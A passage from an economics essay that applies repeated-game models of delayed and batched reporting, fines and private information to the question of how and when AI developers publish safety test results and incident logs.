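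Customers can also group the results themselves, as in another of Obara and Bhaskar's constructions, where customers divide time into blocks and assign them alternately to two separate accounts. Suppose that a developer tests monthly and publishes each result three months late. Results from January to April go on one account, those from May to August on the other, and those from September to December on the first again. April's result comes out at the end of July, so by September customers know all four results from the first block. A single pass clears the developer. If it fails all four tests, a lottery decides whether customers permanently stop buying in that account's months.

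This arrangement also gives 0.875, though no two results come out on the same day. It works because the developer chooses how careful to be in all four months before it sees any of their results. The developer must be more patient, however, because it loses only half of its future business when a block fails. The relationship must therefore be worth about 10,000 months of profit, compared with 5,000 for the four-month batch.

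### Why a predictable lag is better than an erratic one

Now suppose that each result comes out either at once or two periods late, with equal probability. The average lag is still one period, but the payoff for a very patient firm falls from 0.75 to about 0.714.

The first period's result has a 50% chance of appearing immediately. If it doesn't, the second period's result has a 50% chance of appearing at the end of that period. Otherwise, the first period's result appears at the end of the third. The wait is therefore zero periods with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.25 and two with probability 0.25, which averages 0.75. Dividing the loss of 0.5 by 1.75 gives 0.286.

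The difference grows with the spread. All the patterns below have an average lag of three periods, and the two lags in each random pattern are equally likely:

| Lag of each result | Expected wait for the first result | Payoff for a very patient firm |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 periods | 3 | 0.875 |
| 2 or 4 periods | 2.75 | 0.867 |
| 1 or 5 periods | 1.94 | 0.830 |
| 0 or 6 periods | 0.98 | 0.748 |

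When half the results come out immediately, the expected wait can't exceed one period, however long the firm holds back the rest. The payoff then can't rise above 0.75, which a fixed lag of one period already achieves.

A fixed lag beats any random lag with the same average, for two reasons. With random lags, a later period's result sometimes appears before the first period's, which shortens the wait for the first result. Discounting also means that an unusually long wait adds less to E than an unusually short one takes away. Obara and Bhaskar state a more general theorem, that adding random variation to any pattern of lags can't raise a patient firm's best payoff. Their October 2019 draft, which appears to be the latest version, leaves the proof for later.

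For an AI developer, this would favour a fixed publication calendar over releasing some results immediately and others months later. However, the formula applies only if lags are unrelated to the results. If a developer published passes faster than failures, customers would start to treat silence as bad news.

### Seller ratings published every k transactions

On sites like eBay, buyers rate sellers they may never deal with again, and some of the ratings are mistaken. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, compares posting every rating as it arrives with updating the seller's profile only once every k transactions, with a summary of the latest k ratings. In the paper's setting, buyers are unsure only about whether sellers will make an effort. If honest sellers earn a high enough profit margin in each period, updating less often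 can produce more cooperation on average and a more efficient market.

The best k balances the risk of punishing honest sellers for mistaken ratings, which rises with frequent updates, against the extra time that rare updates give dishonest sellers to cheat before anyone finds out, according to an account of the research by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business. Dellarocas derives formulas for the best k, and the school says they show that in several realistic settings a site should update profiles less often than after every transaction.

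The monthly safety tests from the previous section show why the profit margin matters. Suppose that a careless month still brings an extra 0.5 and the interest rate is 10% a year, but the developer's monthly profit from cooperation varies. The all-failures rule, which is simpler than Dellarocas's mechanism, then works only if the profit is at least as large as the figure shown:

| Months per report | Smallest monthly profit |
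|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 43 |

Under this rule, the best interval is the longest that the developer's profit can support. A developer that earns 1 a month should report every two months, and one that earns 5 should report every three months. A developer with a low profit has little to lose when the report comes out, so it needs more frequent reports to stay careful.

### Whether the gain comes from the wait or the summary

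Dellarocas's slower method delays ratings, groups them and removes their detail together, so its success doesn't show which change helped. His earlier paper, *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003), separates these changes. It studies a site that updates a seller's profile after every sale but shows buyers only roughly how many of the last N ratings were negative. The seller auctions one item per period, and buyers bid more when they expect it to be good.

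In that model, the greatest efficiency the site can achieve doesn't depend on N, the number of ratings it summarises. Showing only the latest rating works as well as summarising the last hundred, and publishing the seller's whole history does no better. If sellers can freely return under a new name, longer summaries are worse than showing only the latest rating. Summarising therefore brings no gain when the site doesn't also make buyers and sellers wait.

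| Model | Release of evidence | Detail | Gain from the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | In batches | Kept | Yes |
| Obara and Bhaskar | Late, one at a time | Kept | Yes |
| Dellarocas (2006) | In batches | Removed | Yes |
| Dellarocas (2003) | At once | Removed | No |

All three models with delayed reporting show a gain, whether or not the reports keep the detail. The 2006 paper also proposes designs that can achieve more than the usual summaries of recent ratings.

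Kandori's theorem rules out a gain from publishing a total instead of a full log on the same date. It also applies to batched reports, because the developer makes all its choices for the period before seeing either the log or the total.

A total is enough for the all-failures rule, because customers need to know only that every test failed, not when or why. But detail can help when one flaw may have caused all the failures, as in the earlier example. Customers couldn't recognise the flaw from a count of four failures, but if the log let them recognise it and disregard that batch, the expected loss per report would fall from about 51 back to 0.5.

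These models therefore support holding evidence back for a time, but give no reason to remove detail from the eventual report.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change on eBay that made buyers' reports about sellers more accurate, and their results also suggest that greater accuracy can improve conduct. Sellers did not leave at a higher rate after the change, which Klein and colleagues take as a sign that sellers had begun to treat buyers better. The change did not make ratings faster, so it doesn't count against delay.

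### When a limited record can help

In the models so far, customers know what kind of firm they face. In practice, they may wonder whether a developer would keep its safety promises on principle, even when breaking them would be more profitable. A developer without such principles can benefit from this doubt by behaving as if it had them. In the example from Cripps and colleagues, a very patient firm can earn close to 2 by doing this, above the limit of 1.67 when customers have no such doubt.

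Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit doesn't last when the evidence is noisy. Suppose customers expect an unprincipled firm to cut corners all the time, and that failure rates are 10% with care and 20% without. If customers think there is a 50% chance that the firm is principled, one failed test lowers it to 33%. If they are 99.9% sure, one failure lowers it only to 99.8%. An unprincipled firm then loses almost nothing by cutting corners once, so it starts to do so, and over many periods customers learn from the failures that it is unprincipled.

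Batching alone wouldn't prevent this, because every result still comes out eventually, but limiting the record might. Ekmekci's *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011) describes a site that has access to all past results and makes an announcement each period, while buyers see only the announcements. If buyers are certain of the seller's type, hiding information can't improve the payoffs the parties can reach, which fits Dellarocas's 2003 result. If the seller may be principled, a suitable rating system can make reputation effects last, unlike in the case Cripps and colleagues studied, where buyers see every past signal.

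This is an argument for withholding some information permanently. It would apply to an AI developer only if customers' trust depended on a belief about the developer's character that a full record would eventually settle. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* also describes ratings that make almost all buyers better off but the seller worse off, which a seller would be unlikely to choose.

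Summaries can also be designed to motivate effort. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) study a worker whose pay depends on how able the market believes the worker to be, and they derive the rating that produces the most effort. This rating is a weighted sum of different kinds of past results, with weights that depend on the age of each result.

In slides from 2016, Hörner and Lambert explain the idea with two noisy measures, one of effort and one of ability. If both are public, the market judges ability from the ability measure alone, so effort doesn't affect pay and the worker makes none. If only the sum is public, working harder makes the worker look more able, so the worker makes some effort. The market expects this effort and allows for it, but a worker who stopped would look less able.

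Here a summary helps without any delay, but only because the market pays for ability and not for effort. A summary could also help with an AI developer if its customers cared only about its safety team's skill. But an audience checking whether the developer kept its promises would use the effort measure directly, and mixing it with a measure of skill would add noise.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, study a market in which each seller's quality changes over time. They find that when average quality is low, keeping records forever eventually causes trade to break down. This result concerns erasing old information, so it gives no reason to delay or condense new reports.

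These arguments for limited records also depend on who decides what to leave out. Hörner and Lambert's rater has no interests of its own and commits to a method in advance, but real raters may have other aims. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) shows that a platform paid by commission has an incentive to inflate sellers' ratings, because higher ratings bring more sales. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-lived player, such as a seller, can erase its own records, which makes building a reputation slow and costly. An AI developer that writes its own safety summary has a similar power over its record, so even a sound argument for a limited record would not justify letting the developer choose what to omit.

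## How the kind of evidence and the kind of penalty change the answer

The monthly tests in the earlier examples give a pass or a fail on a known date. But much safety evidence, such as a user's complaint that a safeguard failed or an outside researcher's confirmation that it held, arrives at no fixed time. In a second model, Pearce and colleagues represent this kind of evidence as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate that depends on the players' conduct.

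In this model, each player chooses its conduct at the start of a period and keeps to it until the end, when everyone sees how many events have occurred. With a longer period, the developer therefore makes fewer decisions as well as fewer reports. By contrast, with the four-month batches described earlier, the developer could still change its conduct every month.

The 1991 model has two partners, but Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, regard one long-lived firm facing a series of short-lived customers as essentially equivalent. In both settings, nobody can punish one side efficiently by rewarding the other, so every penalty lowers the value of the relationship.

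### Good news: counting passed checks

A good-news signal is an event that happens more often when the developer takes care. Suppose outside researchers confirm on average 12 times a year that a safeguard works if the developer takes care, and 9 times a year if the developer cuts corners. Cooperation is worth π = 1 a year to each side, and cutting corners brings the developer an extra g = 0.5 a year.

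A passed check is evidence of care, so the audience has to punish a shortage of passes. The strongest evidence of carelessness is a period with no passes at all. Over t years, this has a probability of e^(−12t) under care and e^(−9t) under carelessness, which gives a likelihood ratio of L = e^(3t). The best payoff for very patient parties is again π − g/(L − 1):

| Length of period | Chance of no passes, careful | Chance of no passes, careless | Likelihood ratio | Payoff |
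|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 37% | 47% | 1.28 | No cooperation |
| Quarter | 5.0% | 10.5% | 2.12 | 0.55 |
| Half-year | 0.25% | 1.1% | 4.48 | 0.86 |
| Year | 0.0006% | 0.012% | 20.1 | 0.97 |

With monthly review, the incentive cost is 1.76, more than cooperation is worth. The shortest period that supports any cooperation is about 49 days.

The annual figure of 0.97 requires extreme patience. A careful developer would go a year without a pass about once in 160,000 years, so the relationship would have to be worth more than 4,000 years of profit for the threat to work. The audience can instead use a less extreme cutoff, under which it may break off dealings after any year with five passes or fewer. A careful developer then faces this risk in 2.0% of years and a careless one in 11.6%. The payoff is 0.89, and the rule works at interest rates of up to about 16% a year. Quarterly review with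 the no-passes rule works at up to 24% but yields only 0.55, so annual review is much better at an ordinary interest rate of 10%.

Most of this gain comes from holding back the results, and the rest from having the developer choose its conduct only once a year. Suppose the audience still waits a year to see the results, but the developer can change its conduct every month without knowing them. One careless month earns the developer 0.042 and multiplies the chance of a year without passes by 1.28. To deter it, the expected loss per report must be at least 0.042/0.28, or about 0.15. Very patient parties therefore get a payoff of 0.85, compared with 0.97 when the developer chooses once a year and zero when everyone sees the results monthly.

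### Bad news: punishing single incidents

A bad-news signal is an event that happens more often when the developer is careless. Suppose serious incidents occur once a year on average if the developer is careful and three times a year if it is careless. An audience that reviews the evidence every hour will almost never see two incidents in one review, so it has to punish single incidents. A single incident is about three times as likely when the developer is careless, however short the review period, so the payoff stays close to 1 − 0.5/(3 − 1) = 0.75.

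More generally, let λ be the rate of incidents under care and μ the rate under carelessness. Very frequent review can support some cooperation if

(μ − λ)/λ > g/π

and the parties are patient enough. The best payoff is then π − gλ/(μ − λ). In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.5, and the rule works at interest rates of up to 300% a year. Fudenberg and Levine derive the same condition for a firm with short-lived customers.

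Hourly review of good news fails because nearly every hour passes without a successful check, whether or not the developer is careful. Such an hour is only 1.0003 times as likely when the developer is careless as when it is careful. To deter carelessness, the audience would have to threaten a penalty after almost every hour, and a careful developer would soon lose the relationship. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) states the general result for arrangements in which all players act alike after every public history. When actions are frequent and events are random, only bad news helps. Full efficiency is possible if bad news reveals a lapse perfectly, but without any bad news the players can do no better than in a single period.

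Less frequent review can still raise the payoff when the evidence is bad news. With monthly review, the audience could ignore single incidents and punish only months with two or more. Such months are eight times as likely under carelessness, so the payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.93. This works only if the relationship is worth at least about 22 months of profit. With daily review, punishing only days with two incidents would require a relationship worth 46 years of profit, and the same rule with hourly review would require about 1,100 years.

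Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, explain why the requirement grows so quickly. The gain from one careless period shrinks in proportion to the period's length, but the chance of two incidents shrinks with the square of that length. Halving the period therefore halves the gain but cuts the chance of the penalty to a quarter. When periods are very short, rules that depend on several incidents at once add almost nothing to incentives.

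### Drifting evidence: why fast reactions can destroy cooperation

Some evidence changes continuously instead of arriving as separate events. Economists often model it as Brownian motion, a random path whose average direction, or drift, depends on the players' conduct. A company's share price moves roughly like this, and an AI model's score on a safety test that the developer runs continually might too.

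Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that sell the same product and secretly choose how much to make. They see a noisy market price that depends only on their total output. If the price moves without sudden jumps and the firms can respond quickly to it, they can't sustain any collusion. This holds even in an example where anyone looking at the price could tell at once whether the firms were colluding. Small, brief departures from the agreement are hard to deter because each one barely affects the price while it lasts.

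The paper explains the effect by considering a period twice as long. The firms could check the price separately in each half, as they would with shorter periods. But if they can't change their output halfway, one combined test deters cheating equally well with fewer false alarms. Longer periods also let a firm gain more from cheating before the others can respond, so an intermediate length supports the most collusion.

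A safety score shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that carelessness lowers the score's expected change over a year by one standard deviation of its normal yearly variation. The audience considers a penalty whenever the score falls into the worst 5% of results for a careful developer. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, as before:

| Review period | Chance of a trigger, careful | Chance of a trigger, careless | Payoff |
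|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5% | 26% | 0.88 |
| Month | 5% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Week | 5% | 6.6% | No cooperation |

With weekly reviews, the audience could match the monthly likelihood ratio of 1.75 only by waiting for a fall of nearly four standard deviations. Such falls are so rare that the relationship would have to be worth about 220 years of profit, compared with 13 months under the monthly rule.

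Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) compare how often the two kinds of evidence lead to mistaken penalties. If a lapse must raise the chance of a penalty in proportion to the period's length, the chance of punishing a careful player in each period is also proportional to that length when the evidence is a sudden event. When the evidence drifts, that chance is roughly proportional to the square root of the length, so dividing the period by 100 would make mistaken penalties about ten times as frequent over a year.

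### When frequent review works after all

The result for drifting evidence assumes that carelessness changes the score's average direction but not how much it fluctuates. Fudenberg and Levine show that the conclusion changes if carelessness makes the score more erratic. Suppose carelessness doubles the score's standard deviation, and the audience punishes readings that differ from the usual value, in either direction, by more than three times a careful developer's standard deviation. A careful developer triggers the rule in 0.27% of periods and a careless one in about 13%. These figures barely depend on whether the periods are days or months, so frequent review remains effective. With very patient parties and a cutoff far enough from the usual value, the payoff can come close to that of full cooperation.

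A real score also adds up many separate events, such as the outcomes of individual test questions. *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) shows that the continuous model can give the wrong answer for such totals. The model works when each event has only two possible outcomes, but with three or more, two processes may look alike once the players add up enough events and still support different amounts of cooperation. A safety score that grades each answer on a five-point scale might therefore behave differently from one that records only passes and failures.

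Delayed communication can also restore cooperation when the evidence remains public. In *The Power of Communication* (Rahman, 2014), a mediator, such as a trade association, secretly tells each of two firms how much to produce. The mediator usually recommends the collusive amount, but occasionally it asks a firm to make a little more or less. It also keeps a secret score for each firm, based on the market price and its recommendation to the other firm. At the end of a long block of periods, the mediator reveals its recommendations, and a firm whose score is too high suffers a penalty.

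A firm that follows its instructions can't tell from the price whether its score is rising or falling, so it never becomes confident that it has escaped the penalty and can safely cheat. The paper's online appendix shows that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full collusion this way, even when they can react almost immediately to prices. They can also do this without the mediator by telling each other their intentions after a delay. The proof assumes that firms can't cheat by arbitrarily small amounts, and it works only for certain relationships between price and output.

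In the appendix, Rahman also criticises the 1991 rule of punishing only when every result in a batch is bad. With frequent actions and noise like Brownian motion, that rule is too lenient to deter cheating, however long the delay. A less extreme cutoff and a secret score solve the problem in his model. Rahman's *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (2014) extends the approach to a wide range of repeated games. But in *Cooperative Institutions* (2014), Evdokimov and Rahman found that delay reduced cooperation in a laboratory game with frequent actions, contrary to the theory.

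Rahman's method would be hard for AI developers to copy directly. It hides each firm's score by giving secret instructions to the other firm, and a single developer with many customers has no equivalent of that other firm.

### Fines transfer value, while boycotts destroy it

All the losses calculated so far arise because the audience punishes by withdrawing trust. A fine paid to the customers would deter carelessness without these losses.

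Suppose that in the earlier example, where a developer fails 10% of monthly tests if it is careful and 20% if it cuts corners, it pays its customers a fine after each failure instead of facing a boycott. Cutting corners gains it 0.5 and raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, so a fine of 0.5/0.1 = 5 is just enough to deter it. A careful developer then pays 0.5 a month on average, which customers can return through a higher monthly price, leaving each side with its full payoff of 1. Batching therefore can't improve on monthly reports when fines are used, whereas with boycotts, four-month batches raised each side's payoff from 0.5 to 0.875.

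Good news works in the same way. In the example with 12 passed checks a year under care and 9 under carelessness, the audience could pay the developer a bonus of one sixth of a year's profit per pass. A developer that cut corners would then lose three bonuses, or half a year's profit, which is exactly what it gains by cutting them. The bonuses would cost the audience an average of twice the developer's yearly profit each year, which it could recover through a lower basic price. Monthly review would then work perfectly well, although it supported no cooperation when the only penalty was lost trust.

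These calculations assume that a contract enforces the payments. Without contracts, players in a repeated game can instead transfer future profits, for example by giving one partner better terms next year at the other's expense. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this method in their 1994 folk theorem for players who see only noisy public signals. They proved that very patient, long-lived players can come close to full cooperation if the signals distinguish between the players' actions well enough. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the method as moving future payoffs along the boundary of what the players can achieve, so that one player's loss is another's gain.

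In the 1994 theorem, the reporting schedule is fixed and the players become more patient, so transfers remove most of the loss without delaying reports. Less patient players still lose something, because the boundary is usually curved, so a large transfer takes more from one player than it gives to the other. Delaying reports can therefore still bring the small gain that Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2025 result allows.

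Transfers also suit evidence that drifts. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, when Brownian signals are frequent, they can provide incentives only through transfers, and the best transfers are approximately proportional to the change in the signal. A contract could therefore adjust the developer's price slightly with each change in its safety score, instead of cancelling the deal when the score falls below a cutoff.

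### When transfers don't work

Transfers depend on evidence that shows who was careless. Suppose an AI developer and a company that builds a product on its model are both responsible for a safeguard, and an auditor tests only the finished product. The product fails 10% of the time if both take care and 20% if either cuts corners. Cutting corners saves each company 0.5. If the developer must pay its partner 5 after every failure, cutting corners raises its expected payment by 0.5, which cancels the saving. But the partner now expects to receive 0.5 more if it cuts corners, so its total gain from doing so rises from 0.5 to 1.

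*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma with only two possible public signals, high and low. A lapse by either player makes the low signal more likely, so the players can't tell from the signal who lapsed.

The lysine cartel of the 1990s, whose members sold an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to monitor a target price, but members couldn't tell from a low price who had sold too much. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how the cartel solved this problem by having a trade association collect each company's sales every month. A company that exceeded its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. This system combined less frequent review with evidence about each company and a penalty that transferred value to the others.

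Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, study cartels whose members can see one another's sales but not prices. They show that collusion is impossible if every firm suffers the same punishment. Penalties that treat firms differently can sustain it by moving future profits from firms that sold too much to those that sold too little.

For AI developers, the effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. A refund to affected customers is a transfer within the relationship. A fine paid to the government is a loss to both the developer and its customers, although the public as a whole may get the money back. Customers who have left by the time the report comes out may be hard to refund, so a long delay could make transfers less effective. A developer close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter carelessness, which would leave the loss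 of trust as the main deterrent.

### Sorting AI safety signals

The models above describe partnerships, cartels and ordinary firms, so applying them to AI safety evidence is an inference. The table applies to parties patient enough for the rules above to work. It also assumes that fines or bonuses are enforceable and that the signal can be attributed to the developer.

| AI safety signal | Closest model | Effect of delay when the penalty is lost trust | Effect of delay when the penalty is a fine or a missed bonus |
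|---|---|---|---|
| Missed publication date | Nearly perfect evidence | Only hurts | Only hurts |
| Rare serious incident | Bad news with a high likelihood ratio | Small gain at most | Little or no gain |
| Stream of minor incidents | Bad news with a low likelihood ratio | Can help considerably | Little or no gain |
| Clean audits at irregular times | Good news | Often necessary for cooperation | Little or no gain |
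| Drifting evaluation score | Continuous noisy evidence | Often necessary for cooperation | Little or no gain |

If a developer promises to publish a safety report by 1 June and doesn't, everyone can see that it has broken its promise. The audience might forgive a good excuse, but it doesn't need more evidence that the breach occurred. Waiting would only give the developer longer to benefit from the breach, as in the earlier calculation for perfect evidence.

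Rare accidents fit the bad-news model well. Fudenberg and Levine give failed surgery, bad reactions to drugs and airplane crashes as examples of events economists should model as Poisson processes. Suppose a careful AI developer has a serious incident once every ten years and a careless one every two years. With π = 1 and g = 0.5, punishing single incidents gives a payoff of about 0.875. An annual review that punished only two or more incidents in the same year would raise this to 0.97. That gain of about 0.1 a year would have to outweigh any harm from keeping the first incident secret.

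Batching makes a much larger difference for minor incidents, such as a user tricking a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. Suppose a careful developer averages 100 of these a year and a careless one 120. A single incident then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which is too low to sustain any cooperation if the audience reacts to each one. The careful developer averages 25 incidents a quarter and the careless one 30. If the audience considers a penalty only when a quarter has 34 or more, the careful developer reaches that number in 5% of quarters and the careless one in 26%.

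The payoff is then about 0.88 if the developer chooses its conduct once a quarter. If it can change its conduct at any time but can't see the running total, the payoff for very patient parties is about 0.77. But a developer could normally see its own incident log, so it might know in March that it had room for a careless week.

Clean audits count as good news only when they arrive at irregular times and nobody notices a missing one. If an auditor visits on the first of every month and announces the result, a failed audit is visible bad news, as with the monthly tests in the earlier examples. A developer can therefore make its audits more useful for prompt disclosure by agreeing to a fixed schedule and publishing failures as well as passes.

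The best schedule for reporting an evaluation score depends on how carelessness affects the score. If skipping safety work makes a model's score decline slowly, the audience should judge the change over many months. If it makes the score swing sharply from one version to the next, frequent results may already be enough. But developers often change the model and the test at the same time, so the audience would first have to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of carelessness.

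## Who sees the evidence before the report is published

The case for batching assumes that nobody, including the developer, sees test results before they are published. But an AI developer that runs its own tests and keeps its own incident log knows how it is doing long before its customers do.

In the four-month example, the audience stops dealing with the developer only if the developer fails all four monthly tests. A careful developer has a 90% chance of passing in January. If it sees that it passed, it knows that no penalty can follow in this batch, so it can cut corners from February to April and gain 1.5 months' profit.

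The other 10% of the time, the developer fails in January and has more reason than before to be careful. Carelessness in February now raises the chance of a breakdown by 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, so the developer would gain 0.5 but lose an expected 5. It stays careful only until its first pass. On average, a developer that sees each result as it arrives would be careless in 2.9 of the four months. It would still take care in January, because a January pass lets it be careless for the rest of the batch. An audience that worked this out would stop dealing on good terms from February.

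Pearce and colleagues make the same point in their 1991 paper, that interim information helps players find better ways to cheat. Without it, a developer can only choose in advance which months to cut corners, which gives 16 possible plans for the batch. A developer that sees each result before choosing its next month's conduct has 32,768 possible plans, and the audience has to make all of them unprofitable.

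If the developer sees each month's results as they arrive, changing how the audience responds to the report can't restore the gain from batching. Suppose the audience wants the developer to take care every month, whatever the earlier results. Carelessness in April gains the developer 0.5 and raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, so the developer must lose at least 5 more after an April failure than after an April pass. Since a careful developer fails 10% of the time, deterring carelessness in April adds at least 0.5 to its expected loss. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, because the developer always knows the results so far. The expected loss is therefore at least 2 per report, or 0.5 a month, the same as with monthly publication. When the results stay sealed until publication, the expected loss is only 0.5 for the whole batch.

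Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the 1991 model avoids this problem because the signals reach all the players together, so the delay gives nobody private information. But a developer that publishes its own log once a quarter can see the evidence before anyone else.

### Gaming a threshold

The same problem arises whenever the penalty depends on reaching a certain total. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied how to pay a risk-averse worker over many periods. In their model, the best pay scheme is linear in the number of times each kind of event occurs, so one more event of a given kind always changes pay by the same amount. They attribute this partly to the worker's wide choice of strategies, which lets the worker "undermine and exploit" more complicated rules. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002), in *The Incentive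 Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, point out that the worker in that model privately learns how things are going and adjusts their later effort.

The stream of minor incidents from the previous section shows how a developer could do this. A careful developer averages 25 incidents a quarter and a careless one averages 30. The audience considers a penalty if the quarterly total reaches 34. If the developer couldn't see the running total, a penalty of about 1.15 years of profit would keep it careful. Suppose instead that it checks the log at the end of February. Being careless in March would gain it 0.042 years of profit.

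| Incidents by the end of February | Chance of reaching 34, careful March | Chance of reaching 34, careless March | Extra expected penalty (years of profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.006% | 0.07% | 0.0007 |
| 17 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.025 |
| 25 | 45% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 34 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A developer with 17 incidents or fewer does better by being careless, and one that has been careful until then will be in this position about 60% of the time. A developer with 25 has a strong reason to take care. If it has already reached 34, further incidents can't leave it worse off, so it may as well be careless until the quarter ends.

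A fixed charge for each incident would remove these opportunities. Carelessness causes 20 extra incidents a year and gains half a year's profit, so the charge would have to be 0.025 years of profit per incident. If the charge took the form of lost trust, a careful developer with 100 incidents a year would lose 2.5 times what cooperation is worth. Payments to customers, like the fines in the previous section, would avoid that loss, which gives them a further advantage over boycotts when a developer can see its own log.

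### Evaluators who keep their judgement to themselves

Economists have studied a similar choice inside firms, where an employer can tell a worker halfway through a project how well it is going or wait until the end. Lizzeri and colleagues model two periods in which the worker's effort determines the chance of success, but only the employer sees the outcome. Pay can't be negative, so the employer can encourage effort only by rewarding success.

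If the employer can choose the pay scheme, withholding feedback between the two attempts costs it less. It can then pay the worker only for succeeding twice, much as the all-failures rule penalises the developer only for failing every time. Under that scheme, a worker who learned that the first attempt had failed would have no reason to try again, so an employer who gives feedback must also pay something for a single success.

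Suppose effort e gives the worker a disutility of e³/3, and the employer wants an average of one success over the two periods. The cheapest scheme has an expected cost of 0.125 without feedback and about 0.20 with it.

If the pay scheme is already fixed, feedback can increase effort. Lizzeri and colleagues show this for a range of schemes in which pay depends only on the number of successes. The worker tries harder in the first period because knowing the result lets them choose a suitable level of effort for the second. Second-period effort may rise or fall, but the average total rises unless each success earns the same amount. The employer also pays the worker more.

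The difference matters for AI because thousands of customers, investors and journalists don't design a reward scheme together. If their reactions are fixed, keeping the developer uninformed may reduce its effort. But the workers in this model can adjust their effort by small amounts, whereas the developer in the four-month example either takes care or doesn't. In that example, seeing the evidence early slightly strengthens the developer's incentive to take care in January and usually removes it afterwards.

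Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, considers a manager who privately judges a worker's results and may lie about them. A manager who saved money by giving a bad rating would be tempted to give one falsely. The manager therefore can't keep what the worker loses, and some value has to be lost to both of them. Fuchs gives the example of baseball teams that fine their players and donate the money to charity.

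Over a fixed number of periods, the best contract penalises the worker only after the worst possible sequence of results, and its expected cost doesn't depend on the number of periods. This penalty is the same reusable threat as in the 1991 paper. Fuchs proves that if the parties don't discount the future, any informative message to the worker before the end would make the best contract unworkable.

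In an open-ended job, the manager can pay a constant wage and say nothing until dismissal. But workers who haven't been fired can infer that their results weren't bad enough for dismissal. Reviews at fixed intervals limit this problem, because a worker who passes one starts the next with a clean record. When the parties are very patient, such reviews come close to full efficiency. Less patient parties can generally do better if the manager remembers earlier results, although the worker then learns something from passing each review.

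Even without feedback, a worker usually has some idea of how the work is going. Chan and Zheng (2009) extend the analysis to workers who evaluate their own work, and find that the loss grows as the workers' evaluations become more correlated with the manager's. As the correlation disappears, the loss approaches the one Fuchs found. Seeing the evidence early is therefore a matter of degree. An AI developer that never sees an outside auditor's results but runs nearly identical tests itself would know almost as much as if the auditor had shared them.

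Several parties can also each hold part of the evidence. In Compte's 1998 paper, *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, players each see their own signals and share them through public messages. They wait several periods before sharing, so in the meantime no player learns how the others are judging them. Fuchs traces such arrangements back to the 1991 paper. An AI developer's customers could similarly record failures and pool their records once a year. This would work only if they didn't complain to the developer before then, and customers with a broken product have every reason to complain immediately.

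### Three ways to hold the evidence

These models suggest that who discovers the evidence matters as much as when the public receives it. The table applies the four-month example to three arrangements. For each, it shows the best payoff very patient parties can get if the developer is to take care every month.

| Arrangement | Who knows a result before publication | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds and reports its own incidents | The developer | 0.50 |
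| An outside party collects the evidence and tells the developer late | The outside party | 0.875 |
| Nobody discovers the event until later | Nobody | 0.875 |

In this example, a developer that reports its own incidents would do equally well with batched or monthly publication, but monthly publication would give its customers the information sooner.

The second arrangement is closest to the 1991 model. Fuchs notes that a third party releases the evidence in that model, so whether the players report truthfully is not an issue. For AI, the third party could be an auditor that runs its own tests on the developer's model and seals the results. The auditor would also have to keep the developer's engineers from seeing the results, which might be difficult if the tests ran on the developer's own computers.

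In the third arrangement, the evidence takes time to appear. Obara and Bhaskar mention a chief executive who invests in long-term projects and can't yet tell which will succeed. In their model, a firm learns the quality of its product only when the public does. An AI developer might be in this position if it filtered dangerous material out of its training data in January and nobody could tell until summer whether the filter had worked.

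But a developer can't create this arrangement by skipping tests, because that loses evidence instead of delaying it. A delay before outsiders learn of a fault doesn't help either if the developer's own monitoring system records the fault immediately.

### The cost of keeping the developer ignorant

In the second arrangement, the auditor might know in January that users can get past a safeguard and not tell the developer until the end of April. The developer can't repair a fault it doesn't know about, so everyone who uses the model in the meantime bears the risk. Delaying only the public report would be less harmful, because the developer could repair the fault before the public knew about it.

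Unrepaired faults also weaken the incentive that the delay was supposed to create. The earlier calculations treat each month's result as independent. If a fault instead makes the model fail every later test in the batch, the report can contain four failures only if the fault was present in January. Once the model passes in January, the all-failures rule no longer deters carelessness in later months.

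The audience would have to penalise other reports too, and could no longer reuse its threats. A lapse in a given month changes the report only if no fault has already appeared. Deterring a lapse therefore adds at least 0.5 to a careful developer's expected loss for January, 0.5/0.9 for February, 0.5/0.81 for March, and 0.5/0.729 for April. The total is at least 2.36 per report, or 0.59 a month, so the payoff is at most 0.41, compared with 0.5 under monthly reporting if the developer repairs each fault as soon as it hears of it.

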